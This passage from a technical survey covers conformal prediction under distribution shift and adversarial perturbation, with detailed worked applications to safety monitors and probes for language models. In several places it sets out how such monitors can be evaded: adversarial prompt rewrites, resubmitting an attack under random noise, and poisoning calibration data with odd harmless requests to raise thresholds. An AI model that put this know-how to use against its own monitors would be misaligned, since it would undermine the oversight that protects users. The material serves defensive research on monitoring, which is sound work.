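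The chi-square distance has a closed form. Let c be the average squared difference between the density ratio and one. If the error rate on the calibration distribution is e, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the error rate in deployment is at most:

e + √(c·e(1−e))

The developer chooses e so that this equals α, then uses the 1−e quantile. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of two under the root, which is correct if the distance is defined as half of c.) With α = 0.05, a chi-square distance of 0.16 requires the 99% quantile, as does a total variation distance of 0.04. The bound approaches zero as e does, so a finite c never makes the guarantee vacuous if there are enough calibration cases.

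The company whose harmless traffic changed from 10% to 50% agent transcripts needs a higher threshold if it knows only the size of the shift. Its density ratios were 0.556 for chats and 5 for transcripts, so c is 0.9 × 0.444² + 0.1 × 4² = 1.78. To stay within a 5% budget under every shift of that size, e must be 0.13%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold is then the highest score, whereas the company could leave 16 cases above the threshold when it knew the ratios.

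A total variation radius would not help here. The false-alarm rate at the company's old threshold rose from 3.8% to 11%, so the total variation distance is at least 0.072, which exceeds the budget.

Chi-square protection does not extend to deployments containing inputs that had no chance of appearing in calibration, because the density ratio is then infinite and no finite radius includes the shift.

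### Small changes to many scores, large changes to a few

A change such as quantization may alter every score slightly. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, describe shifts with two numbers. All but a share ρ of the scores move by at most ε, and the rest can move anywhere. The worst-case threshold is:

(1−α+ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε

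The higher quantile protects against the few large changes, and adding ε protects against the many small ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same threshold for safe planning. With α = 0.05, ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, a developer takes the 97% quantile and adds 0.1. Setting ε to zero gives the total variation threshold.

| Permitted shift in the scores | Quantile of the calibration scores | Added to it | When the guarantee is vacuous |
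|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of at most ρ | 1−α+ρ | Nothing | ρ is α or more |
| Chi-square distance of at most c | 1−e, where e + √(c·e(1−e)) = α | Nothing | Too few calibration cases for this quantile |
| Lévy–Prokhorov: all but a share ρ move by at most ε | 1−α+ρ | ε | ρ is α or more, or ε pushes the threshold past every possible score |

The finite-sample correction matters in the example with a 99% quantile. Aolaritei and colleagues give a simple but conservative formula that would require 199 cases, whereas the ordinary conformal rank achieves the same guarantee with 99.

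Their experiments show how hard it is to justify ε. They added random noise to images and changed a known share of the labels, so they could set ρ to that share. In theory, ε is the size of the noise multiplied by a limit on how fast the score can change with the input. They found this limit too loose in practice and used a multiplier of two instead, which kept coverage valid in their tests. This is evidence about those images and classifiers, but it doesn't prove that two is enough for another model.

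They also tested on wildlife photographs from new camera positions. The best pairs of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about seven of the 182 possible classes in each set. They found these pairs by measuring coverage on labelled photographs from the new positions, but a developer with such labels could recalibrate directly.

This guarantee is an average over a shifted population. Certificates for bounded changes to each individual input need a separate argument.

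### Measuring distance on scores

The distance between raw inputs can be useless as a radius for language models. Suppose every deployment prompt includes today's date and no calibration prompt does. The total variation distance between the two sets of prompts is then one, the maximum, even if the probe ignores dates and its scores have the same distribution on both sets. The distance between scores is never larger than the distance between inputs, because every event about the scores is also an event about the inputs. Barber and colleagues give a regression example in which the distance between the original and swapped data stays well above zero, while the distance between their prediction errors shrinks towards zero.

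Even total variation between scores includes differences that cannot affect coverage, which depends only on the probability that the score is at most a threshold t. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference in this probability over all t, so it can replace total variation in the basic bound and in the inflated quantile. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total variation bound cannot establish 90% coverage at any setting, but a bound based on Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances can.

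These distances don't change if a developer rescales the scores without changing their order, but the ε in a Lévy–Prokhorov radius does. For example, a probe's output might move from 0.98 to 0.99, which is a change of 0.01 as a probability but about 0.7 on the log-odds scale, so the developer has to state the scale along with ε. Any radius for scores also applies to only one probe, and a retrained probe needs a new radius.

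### What unlabelled data can establish

Deployment inputs are often available long before anyone labels them. For a classifier, the true label's score on a new input is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all possible labels. Correia and Louizos use this to enclose the unknown distribution of true scores between two known ones. They then use these two distributions to bound the coverage gap with optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

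Their main bound limits the gap averaged over all α from zero to one. An average gap of 0.02 would still allow a gap of 0.20 over a tenth of that range, possibly including the α that the developer needs. They also derive bounds for a single α, but find these less useful for their main purpose of choosing weights for the calibration cases that minimize the bound.

The weights raised coverage in practice but did not fully restore it. On the most severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, coverage was 29.8% without correction, against a target of 90%. Weights based on the lowest and highest scores raised it to 74.7%. A second version reached 84.0% by assuming that the distribution of true scores lies between the score distributions for labels drawn from the model's own predictions and for random labels. This is not guaranteed, and the prediction sets contained 266 of the 1,000 classes on average.

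Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, treat the classifier's own predictions as labels for the deployment inputs. They prove that coverage is at least 1−α minus two terms:

1. The classifier's loss on the original data, which counts every misclassified case in full and some correct but uncertain cases in part.
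2. A shift term, which multiplies the average distance that inputs within each class have moved by a limit on how fast the classifier's margin can change.

If the loss is 0.10 and the shift term is 0.03, nominal coverage of 95% becomes a guarantee of 82%. The proof also assumes that the share of each class stays the same and that the developer can bound the shift within each class in advance.

Treating predictions as labels can give lower coverage than keeping the old threshold. With the paper's score, a finite threshold produces sets with at most one label, apart from ties, so coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. On mildly altered images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, treating predictions as labels gave 42.0% coverage for a target of 80%, while the old threshold gave 75.4%. Siahkali and colleagues improved on this by giving random labels to the inputs where the classifier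 was uncertain. This raised coverage to 93.1%, but the sets contained 15 labels on average, compared with about six after calibration on true labels from the shifted data. On the most heavily altered handwritten digits, the improved method reached only 52.5% coverage.

No method can use unlabelled data alone to limit a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose two deployments have identical inputs, but a pattern of activations means "stripes" in one, as it did in calibration, and "spots" in the other because of fine-tuning. A method that receives only the activations must return the same set for both, so it can guarantee coverage in each only by including both concepts. The bounds above depend either on assumptions that exclude such a change or on a range of scores wide enough to include it. For a confident classifier with two labels, the lowest and highest scores are close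 to opposite ends of the scale, so that range excludes very little.

False-alarm rates are an exception when harm is rare. If an alarm flags 5% of all traffic and at most 1% of the traffic is harmful, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05/0.99, or about 5.05%, even if every flagged case is harmless. The 1% limit must still come from outside the unlabelled data, but it may be easier to defend than a limit on the distance between distributions.

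### Who sets the radius

The calibration data cannot determine how much future data will differ from them. As a starting point, Cauchois and colleagues suggest searching the calibration data for large groups of similar inputs with poor coverage and choosing a radius big enough to protect them. They tested this on new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, which other researchers had built using the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% on CIFAR-10 against a target of 95%, and 80% on ImageNet against a target of 90%. The robust sets had higher coverage and were not much larger. Cauchois and colleagues call their method heuristic and leave the "right" level of robustness open. The method protects against future shifts that resemble variation already in the data, but a new type of agent task may cause a shift that does not.

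Coverage can also hold when the shift is larger than the chosen radius. In another experiment, they used a radius of 0.01 on nine regression datasets. Average coverage stayed above the target on five datasets where the measured shift in the inputs was between 0.02 and 3.65. Those shifts were evidently much less harmful than the worst-case shifts of the same size.

Measuring the radius directly takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent harmless scores from calibration and 1,000 from deployment, a standard inequality leaves an uncertainty of about 0.09 in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance at 95% confidence, which is more than the entire 5% budget. A developer who has 1,000 harmless cases from deployment would do better to calibrate on them. A radius is most useful before such cases exist, or as protection against the next change.

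Past changes can at least show that a proposed radius is too small. If the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose by eight percentage points when customers last adopted a new tool, a radius of 0.04 is hard to defend for the next tool. The developer benefits from a small radius because it allows a lower threshold and a better detection rate, so an independent evaluator should review the choice before anyone sees the test results.

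For total variation, the developer can also let each customer choose how large a shift to allow for. An alarm certified at 1% on the calibration distribution stays within a 5% budget up to a distance of 0.04, and within a 10% budget up to 0.09. If the developer publishes the 1% figure and the data behind it, each customer can add the distance justified by its own traffic.

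## Recalibrating with new labels during deployment

Density ratios and robust radii both require the developer to know something about the shift in advance. A developer without that knowledge has to learn from the true outcomes of new cases during deployment.

### A fresh calibration set

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of deployment cases and run the ordinary conformal procedure on them. This restores the guarantee after any shift, as long as later cases come from the same distribution as the sample. The sample has to be random because if reviewers label only the cases that users complain about, the new scores won't represent the rest of the traffic.

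A new threshold doesn't repair a model that has become worse. It can restore 90% coverage on average while the sets remain wrong for most inputs of a new kind. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address this with an audit model, a second classifier that predicts whether the deployed one is right:

1. Split the newly labelled cases at random into two parts.
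2. On one part, record whether the deployed classifier's top answer is correct, and train the audit model to predict this. It can use the input, the classifier's confidence or its internal activations, so an audit model can itself be a probe.
3. Compute new scores from the audit model's estimates. With two labels, if the classifier answers "harmful" and the audit model gives this a 70% chance of being right, "harmful" gets a probability of 0.7 and "harmless" gets 0.3.
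4. Calibrate these scores on the other part in the usual way.

The guarantee of average coverage comes from step 4 and holds even if the audit model is useless. A good audit model changes which cases get larger sets. Zhou and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and tested it on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 new labels, every method reached the 90% target on average, but plain recalibration gave much lower coverage on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited sets improved coverage on those images without becoming much larger.

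Another version of the method calibrates separately for cases that the audit model classifies as reliable and unreliable. Its guarantee is exact for the groups the audit model assigns. For the truly unreliable cases, the guaranteed coverage falls by (1+α) times the share of all cases assigned to the wrong group, divided by the share that are truly unreliable. If α = 0.1, 20% of cases are truly unreliable, and the audit model assigns 5% of all cases to the wrong group, guaranteed coverage falls by 1.1 × 0.05/0.2 = 27.5 percentage points, from 90% to 62.5%. Developers can't calculate this loss from the data because the true groups aren't observed.

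### Separate thresholds for many classes

Coverage can be high on average but very low in some classes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated an image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs. Its prediction sets contained the right label for 98.1% of all photographs, but for only 19.2% of those in the lowest-coverage class of the 65.

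To guarantee coverage in every class, they apply the binomial rule for certified thresholds to each class and divide the accepted risk δ among all K classes. A finite threshold then requires this many deployment labels per class:

m ≥ log(δ/(2K)) / log(1−α)

Recalibrating 60 classes separately, with 90% coverage and 95% confidence, takes 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. A single threshold would need only 29 labels.

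A finite threshold may still be much higher than necessary. To bring every threshold within ε of the best one, the number of labels per class has to grow in proportion to log(K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate in the worst case.

Rare classes increase the number of labels needed. If a class makes up 0.1% of traffic, a developer has to label about 74,000 random cases to find 74 examples of it. In a simulation with 345 classes, 31,395 labels would have been just enough if split equally among the classes. But when class frequencies differed by up to ten to one, 59% of the thresholds were infinite on average.

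Recalibrating with too few labels can be worse than keeping the old thresholds. Han and colleagues tested a classifier of 60 human actions on people who were not in the calibration data. With 19 new labels per action, ordinary recalibration averaged 75.7% coverage on the six weakest actions. The old class thresholds averaged 79.3%, with smaller sets. Recalibration matched the old thresholds only at about 42 labels per action. With 79 labels per action, certified thresholds gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration.

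A false-alarm guarantee needs fewer labels than a detection guarantee because it concerns only harmless cases. Guaranteeing detection of 90% of attacks in each of 12 families would require 59 examples per family by the same formula. All of them would have to come from deployment, where attacks that evade the monitor are hard to find.

### Updating after every case

A fresh calibration set becomes outdated at the next shift. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method that keeps adjusting, adaptive conformal inference, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It changes the error level used for each case according to whether the last set was right:

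α_next = α_t + γ(α − error_t)

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level used for case t, and γ is the step size. The error is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. If the level falls below zero, the set contains every outcome. If it rises above one, the set is empty.

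The guarantee follows from adding up the updates:

1. After T cases, the average error minus α equals (α₁ − α_T+1)/(γT), where α₁ is the starting level and α_T+1 the final one.
2. The level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. Below zero the set cannot miss, so the level rises again, and above one the set always misses, so the level falls.
3. The average error therefore differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

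With a starting level of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000. It is this large almost entirely because it allows for too few errors. Steps 1 and 2 also show that the average error can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.6 points after 1,000 cases.

This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by a malicious opponent (Principato and Stoltz, 2026, *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*). But the developer gets a long-run average instead of a probability for the next case, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee. The average allows all the errors to fall on one group, such as agent transcripts if they make up 5% of cases.

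The guarantee can also hold while the sets are useless, with no visible failure. Suppose a shift makes every finite threshold wrong. After a few misses the level drops below zero, and from then on each miss takes 19 successes to undo. The method then repeats a cycle of one miss followed by 19 sets that contain everything, and its error rate is exactly 5%. Principato and Stoltz cite a proof that no method can give a useful limit on set size for adversarial sequences without further assumptions. Developers who use this method should therefore report how often the threshold was infinite.

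A large step size γ lets the threshold adapt quickly but makes it unstable, and the best value depends on how fast the data change. Gibbs and Candès's follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes γ as data arrive, aiming to perform well over every interval of a chosen length.

### When most outcomes stay hidden

Adaptive conformal inference needs the outcome of every case. For an alarm, a developer can nearly meet this requirement by having reviewers examine every flagged case. The reviewers identify the false alarms, and the developer can count every unflagged case as harmless and correctly passed. Some unflagged cases will be missed attacks, but as with unlabelled traffic, these hardly affect the false-alarm rate if harm is rare.

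Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a system that gets much less information. For each input, it either returns a prediction set or asks a human or a stronger model for the label. It never learns whether the sets it returned were right. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep a list of candidate thresholds, each with a weight.
2. For each input, ask for the label with a small fixed probability.
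3. After asking, work out how every candidate would have done. A candidate earns credit if its set contains the true label, and more credit if the threshold is tight. Update the weights accordingly.
4. For all other inputs, pick a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and return its set.

Random queries give an unbiased estimate of how each candidate performs on the whole stream. The method queries labels for a fraction T^(−1/3) of T inputs, or about 400 of 8,000. If each query counts as a miss, expected coverage with M candidates is at least β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where the user chooses β. With 32 candidates and 8,000 inputs, this bound is 23.6 percentage points below β, so β = 0.95 guarantees only 71% expected coverage. With a million inputs, the gap is 4.7 points.

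Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a text classifier that labels each prompt as "safe" or as one of 13 kinds of risk. They trained it on ordinary prompts, then ran it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites, which disguise the underlying request. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on the ordinary prompts and 59.1% on the rewrites. With β = 0.75 and 64 candidates, coverage on the rewrites was 72.1%, above the guaranteed level of about 48%, and the sets contained an average of three of the 14 labels. If a set includes both "safe" and a kind of risk, someone still has to decide whether to block the prompt.

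Adaptive conformal inference produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the gap was modest given that it used every label and the new method used about 5%. The theorem holds for any sequence fixed in advance, even one built by someone who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not when an attacker rewrites each prompt after seeing the monitor's response to the last one.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use "online" in a different sense in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026). Their monitor scores a language model's response while the model is still writing it, and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate this threshold once, on labelled cases that they assume to be exchangeable with deployment, so it needs recalibrating after a shift. In tests on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, their thresholds kept false alarms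 within the target, but the detection rate depended on which safety score they used. It was close to 100% on one dataset with a classifier trained to spot harm word by word, and below 80% on another with the general-purpose Llama Guard.

### Detecting drift

Constant labelling is expensive, so a developer may prefer to label new cases only when something seems to have changed. A conformal test martingale tests for such a change by betting against exchangeability. Each new case gets a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high as its score. If the cases are exchangeable and the test breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

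The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case, where p is that case's p-value. An unusually high score with p = 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches c to at most 1/c. An alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely, however long it runs. With this bet, the alarm needs at least 12 cases to sound, even if every p-value is close to zero.

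An ordinary martingale also reacts to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis predictor used on a growing share of young adults, whose risk is easier to predict. Its system runs one test on the inputs and another on the scores of the true outcomes. When the input test detects a change, the system weights the calibration data by an estimated density ratio. The outcome test then raises an alarm only if the weighted data still don't match the new cases. If only the outcome test detects a change, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both tests do, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to work.

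On three datasets where that relation changed, the outcome test needed 116 to 190 labelled cases on average to raise an alarm, with a 1% limit on false alarms. A method that tracks coverage errors directly needed 537 to 803. A developer who labels one case in 100 would therefore see at least 11,600 cases on average before the outcome test raised an alarm. The limit on false alarms also assumes that the estimated density ratio is exactly right, so an alarm may only mean that the estimate is poor.

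Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a safety classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In 86.8% of 800 runs, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The other runs failed because of false alarms.

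These changes were drastic, however, because each stream switched at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts were harmful, the harmful ones had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the monitor detected them 80% of the time. It would probably miss an attack campaign that made up 1% of traffic.

Ordinary variety in traffic also triggered the drift detector. On a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. The detector therefore needs a representative calibration set too, and it can't distinguish a harmful shift from ordinary traffic missing from that set.

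A classifier can also lose accuracy with little change in its scores. Leong collected 22 attack prompts that had fooled one of the classifiers and fed them to its monitor, which missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. The classifier gave most of these prompts the same low scores as safe ones, so the monitor had little to detect.

Regularly labelling a small random sample is a more direct check because it measures the error rate the developer promised. If an alarm's false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 11%, a sample of 100 harmless cases will contain ten or more false alarms about 67% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, this will happen about 3% of the time.

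### Where the labels come from

All of these methods except score monitoring need true outcomes, which are much easier to get for some interpretability outputs than for others. If a region should preserve a classifier's prediction, the developer can check it by running the classifier on that region alone. Adaptive conformal inference could therefore update after every image without human labeling. It would also avoid the gap in Alkhatib and Lowry's proof, which assumes that enlarging a region never undoes a preserved prediction. The limit on excess errors only requires that the whole image preserve the prediction, because the method highlights the whole image when the level falls below zero. However, it may highlight whole images often.

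People can annotate the concepts in new images, though the work grows with the number of concepts. For neuron labels, a developer can annotate images from deployment and repeat the labelling procedure. But a single image isn't enough to tell whether a neuron's label is right, so an online update has no per-image error to use. For a counterfactual on a loan application, the outcome becomes known only if the applicant makes the suggested change, gets the loan and then repays it or defaults, which can take years.

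A stronger model can label harmful requests cheaply, but the coverage guarantee then applies to that model's labels rather than the true ones. If 3% of its labels are wrong, prediction sets that miss those labels 5% of the time could miss the true labels as much as 8% of the time.

The problem is worst for claims about hidden intent, such as the claim that a model is deceiving its user or believes it is being tested. The only sign of such a belief may be in the activations, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer who reads only the text would then label the case "unaware" and count a probe's correct alarm as a false positive. Recalibrating on those labels would raise the threshold until the probe no longer flagged the cases it was built to find. More labels of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same error.

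Developers can create cases with known labels, for instance by training a model to pursue a hidden goal. These cases don't come from deployment, so the developer again has to justify applying the threshold to different data. Developers can also train a probe to predict an event that can be observed later in deployment. Two of Gao's probes predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction or fail its task. A developer can keep recalibrating this kind of probe, but the guarantee covers the model's behavior rather than its intentions.

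## Keeping coverage when inputs are perturbed within a fixed limit

If the deployment data differ only by a small alteration to each input, such as sensor noise, a developer can set a safe threshold in advance, without new labels, instead of recalibrating after the change. Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold by the most that an alteration within a fixed limit can add to the score. If the original input's score was within the old threshold, the altered input's score is within the new one, so coverage is still at least 1−α.

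This argument assumes that the unperturbed input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. It also requires a proven limit on how much a perturbation can change the score, which is difficult to obtain for a neural network.

### A linear probe

The limit on how far the score can move is easy to find for a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the activations move by at most ε, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, the score moves by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. For example, if a probe reads 4,096 activations and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, ‖w‖ is 0.64. If ε is 0.5, the score can then move by at most 0.32.

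The limit depends heavily on how distance is measured. If each activation can separately change by up to 0.5, the limit becomes 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 20.48, which is 64 times as large.

For an alarm, the correction also depends on which error the developer wants to limit. Raising the threshold by 0.32 keeps the false alarm rate at or below its target even if someone perturbs harmless cases. But an attacker perturbs harmful cases to lower their scores, and a higher threshold makes it easier for those cases to avoid detection. To protect the detection rate, the developer would calibrate the threshold on harmful cases and then lower it by 0.32, which causes more false alarms. One threshold can protect both rates only if a gap of at least 0.64 separates most harmless scores from most harmful ones.

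This bound applies to changes in the activations, but an attacker changes the input, and the layers before the probe can amplify a small change. A guarantee for inputs therefore has to account for the whole network. Researchers do this by adding noise to the input or by analysing the network's weights.

### Averaging the score over noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a score with its average over many noisy copies of the input. The average changes slowly even if the original score jumps, because two nearby inputs have largely overlapping sets of noisy copies. The method works as follows:

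1. Start with a nonconformity score between 0 and 1.
2. Add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and average the score over this noise.
3. Apply the inverse normal function Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.90 into 1.28, for example.
4. Calibrate as usual on the converted scores, then add ε/σ to the threshold, where ε is the perturbation budget.

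With a budget of 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the threshold rises by 0.5 on the converted scale. The inverse standard normal CDF converts a smoothed score of 0.90 to 1.28. The perturbation can raise this to 1.78, which converts back to 0.963.

The score most sensitive to a shift is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. If its average over the noisy copies is 0.90, the input lies 1.28 standard deviations inside the boundary. Within the perturbation limit, the input can move another half a standard deviation inward, which raises the average to 0.963. No other score with the same starting average can rise further, regardless of the network or the number of pixels.

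A budget of 0.125 is small. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and if these range from 0 to 1, spreading the budget evenly changes each by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Adding more noise makes the same budget easier to protect against, but it also makes the image harder to classify, so researchers usually use networks trained on noisy images.

### The flawed proof and its repair

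Gendler and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). Their proof uses the exact average over the noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. In practice they averaged a finite number of noisy copies, and the proof did not account for the error this introduced. Yan, Romano and Weng pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) that this made the guarantee invalid for the method as implemented, even though the method had worked well in experiments.

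Bounding the error of every average does not solve the problem, because the threshold depends on all the calibration cases, so all the bounds must hold at once. In an example from the paper, with 10,000 calibration cases and 99.9% confidence in each bound, the confidence that all the bounds hold is only 0.0045%.

The repaired method, RSCP+, uses the estimated average itself as the nonconformity score. Each case gets its own independent noise, so the estimated scores are exchangeable and the ordinary conformal guarantee applies to them. Exact averages are then needed only to compare the original and perturbed versions of the new input:

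1. The exact average for the original input is at most b above its estimate, except with probability β.
2. The perturbation raises the exact average by at most ε/σ on the converted scale.
3. The estimate for the perturbed input is at most b above its exact average, except with probability β.

With N noisy copies, b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). The developer aims for coverage of 1−α+2β on unperturbed data to offset possible failures in steps 1 and 3.

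For N = 256 and β = 0.001, this raises the coverage target by only 0.2 percentage points, but b is 0.116 and is added to the threshold twice. If the calibrated threshold is 0.64 and the averages are exact, allowing for a perturbation of up to half a standard deviation raises the threshold to 0.80. RSCP+ first adds 0.116 to get 0.756, allows for the perturbation to get 0.884, then adds 0.116 again to reach 1. Since no score exceeds 1, the prediction set contains every label.

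In the experiments, RSCP+ with the original scores and a 90% coverage target returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, so the repaired guarantee was correct but uninformative.

Yan, Romano and Weng then changed the score to make the sets smaller. They ranked each score against 500 held-out cases and passed the rank through a steep S-shaped function. With the right settings, few true labels have scores near the threshold, so the developer can raise the threshold without a large increase in coverage and set size. The average CIFAR-10 set shrank to 2.29 labels with 256 noisy copies and 1.82 with 4,096. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.25, the smallest sets averaged 59 labels and also required a tighter error bound. The "up to 4.36×" improvement in the abstract compares the new CIFAR-10 sets with sets that contained every label.

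### Smaller sets with fewer noisy copies

RSCP+ uses only the average of the noisy scores. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the copies score 0 and half score 1, or that all of them score close to 0.5. A perturbation of half a standard deviation could raise the average to 0.69 in the first case but could barely change it in the second. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, use the whole distribution of noisy scores to tell these cases apart. Their method, CAS, gave smaller sets than RSCP at every budget they tested, although most of these comparisons left out the correction for a finite number of copies.

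CAS also protects against tampering with the calibration data. In one experiment, changing the labels of two calibration images lowered ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 85.9%. CAS used the most cautious threshold consistent with up to two changed labels, which kept coverage at 90.1% and increased the average set size from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. Someone could tamper with an alarm's calibration data by submitting unusual but harmless requests that score high. If these entered the calibration set, they would raise the threshold and let more attacks through, without causing more false alarms.

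Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced the number of copies by turning each noisy score into a yes or no. Their method, BinCP, uses scores for which higher means a better fit:

1. Fix a share of noisy copies, such as 60%.
2. Find the highest cut-off that the true label's score reaches in at least 60% of the copies, for about 90% of the calibration images.
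3. Work out how far a perturbation can reduce this share. With a budget of half a standard deviation, 60% can fall to 40%.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score reaches the cut-off in at least 40% of the copies.

BinCP needs only the one certificate from step 3, whereas CAS computes at least one for every calibration or test image. Yes-or-no results also have tighter confidence intervals, so after correcting for sampling error, BinCP gave small CIFAR-10 sets with about 150 copies, while CAS needed at least 2,000. On ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, CAS returned every label, so the two methods could be compared only at a lower target. BinCP also accepts unbounded scores, such as the raw output of a linear probe.

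*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces a later method, RCP1, which adds noise only once to each calibration and test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a higher coverage target. RCP1 calculates this target in the same way as for the smoothed score. For 90% coverage, a budget of half a standard deviation requires a target of 96.3%, while a budget of two standard deviations requires a target of 99.95% and more than 1,900 calibration cases.

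The proof works with each input's own chance of coverage when the noise is random:

1. On average over inputs, this chance is at least 96.3% without a perturbation.
2. For each input, a perturbation can lower the chance only by the amount that the smoothing formula allows.
3. **That formula is convex, so the average chance after the perturbation is at least what the formula gives for the average chance before it, which is 90%.**

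RCP1's sets were about as large as BinCP's with 64 to 128 copies. RCP1 processed 5,000 ImageNet images on a large model in under three minutes, compared with almost six hours for BinCP with 128 copies.

The same formula applies to an alarm that adds noise to its input. If perturbations are limited to half the noise's standard deviation, a false-alarm rate of 1.6% on unperturbed harmless cases can rise to at most 5%, and a detection rate of 80% on unperturbed harmful cases can fall no lower than 63%.

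The one-copy guarantee holds only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose a perturbation that defeats the guarantee, so the system must draw fresh noise after each input arrives. But with fresh noise, the same input can give different results each time it is submitted. If an alarm catches a given attack 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Averaging over more copies makes the result more consistent.

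### Analysing the network directly

A neural-network verifier takes a network's weights and a region of inputs, and computes bounds on the network's output across that region. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to use these bounds. The first keeps the ordinary threshold and gives each label of a new input the lowest score it could have had within the perturbation limit. The second replaces each calibration score with the highest it could reach within that limit, and scores new inputs as usual. The second method needs the verifier only during calibration, but the developer has to recalibrate whenever the limit changes.

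The proofs are short and don't require noise, sampling or bounded scores. The method, VRCP, also works with any distance measure the verifier supports, including one that limits the change to each pixel separately. But it requires access to the network's weights, and on large networks the most precise verifiers take too long, while faster ones give bounds too loose to be useful. Jeary and colleagues tested only small and medium-sized networks. Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds with a larger network on CIFAR-100.

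On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a 90% coverage target, VRCP's sets averaged 4.45 labels when it applied the verifier to new inputs and 5.02 when it applied it during calibration. RSCP+ returned all ten labels. The transformation that had worked well for Yan, Romano and Weng gave an average of 8.36 labels, because the sets still contained all ten for many choices of held-out images.

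Under a standard attack with this budget, ordinary conformal prediction covered 87.8% of images with an average of 1.72 labels per set. VRCP covered 98.6%, but its sets were more than twice as large. The measured loss it prevented was about two percentage points, although a stronger attack might have caused a larger one. The benefit was clearer in a simulated game that involved predicting the total reward of several agents. With the largest budget, an attack reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 74.5%, while VRCP kept coverage above 96% with intervals up to 75% longer.

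| Method | Requirements | Computation per new input | Set size in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+ | Score between 0 and 1, no access to weights | 256 noisy copies | CIFAR-10, budget 0.125: all 10 labels, or 2.29 with the transformed score |
| BinCP | Any score, no access to weights | About 150 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 | About half of VRCP's at a budget of 0.02 |
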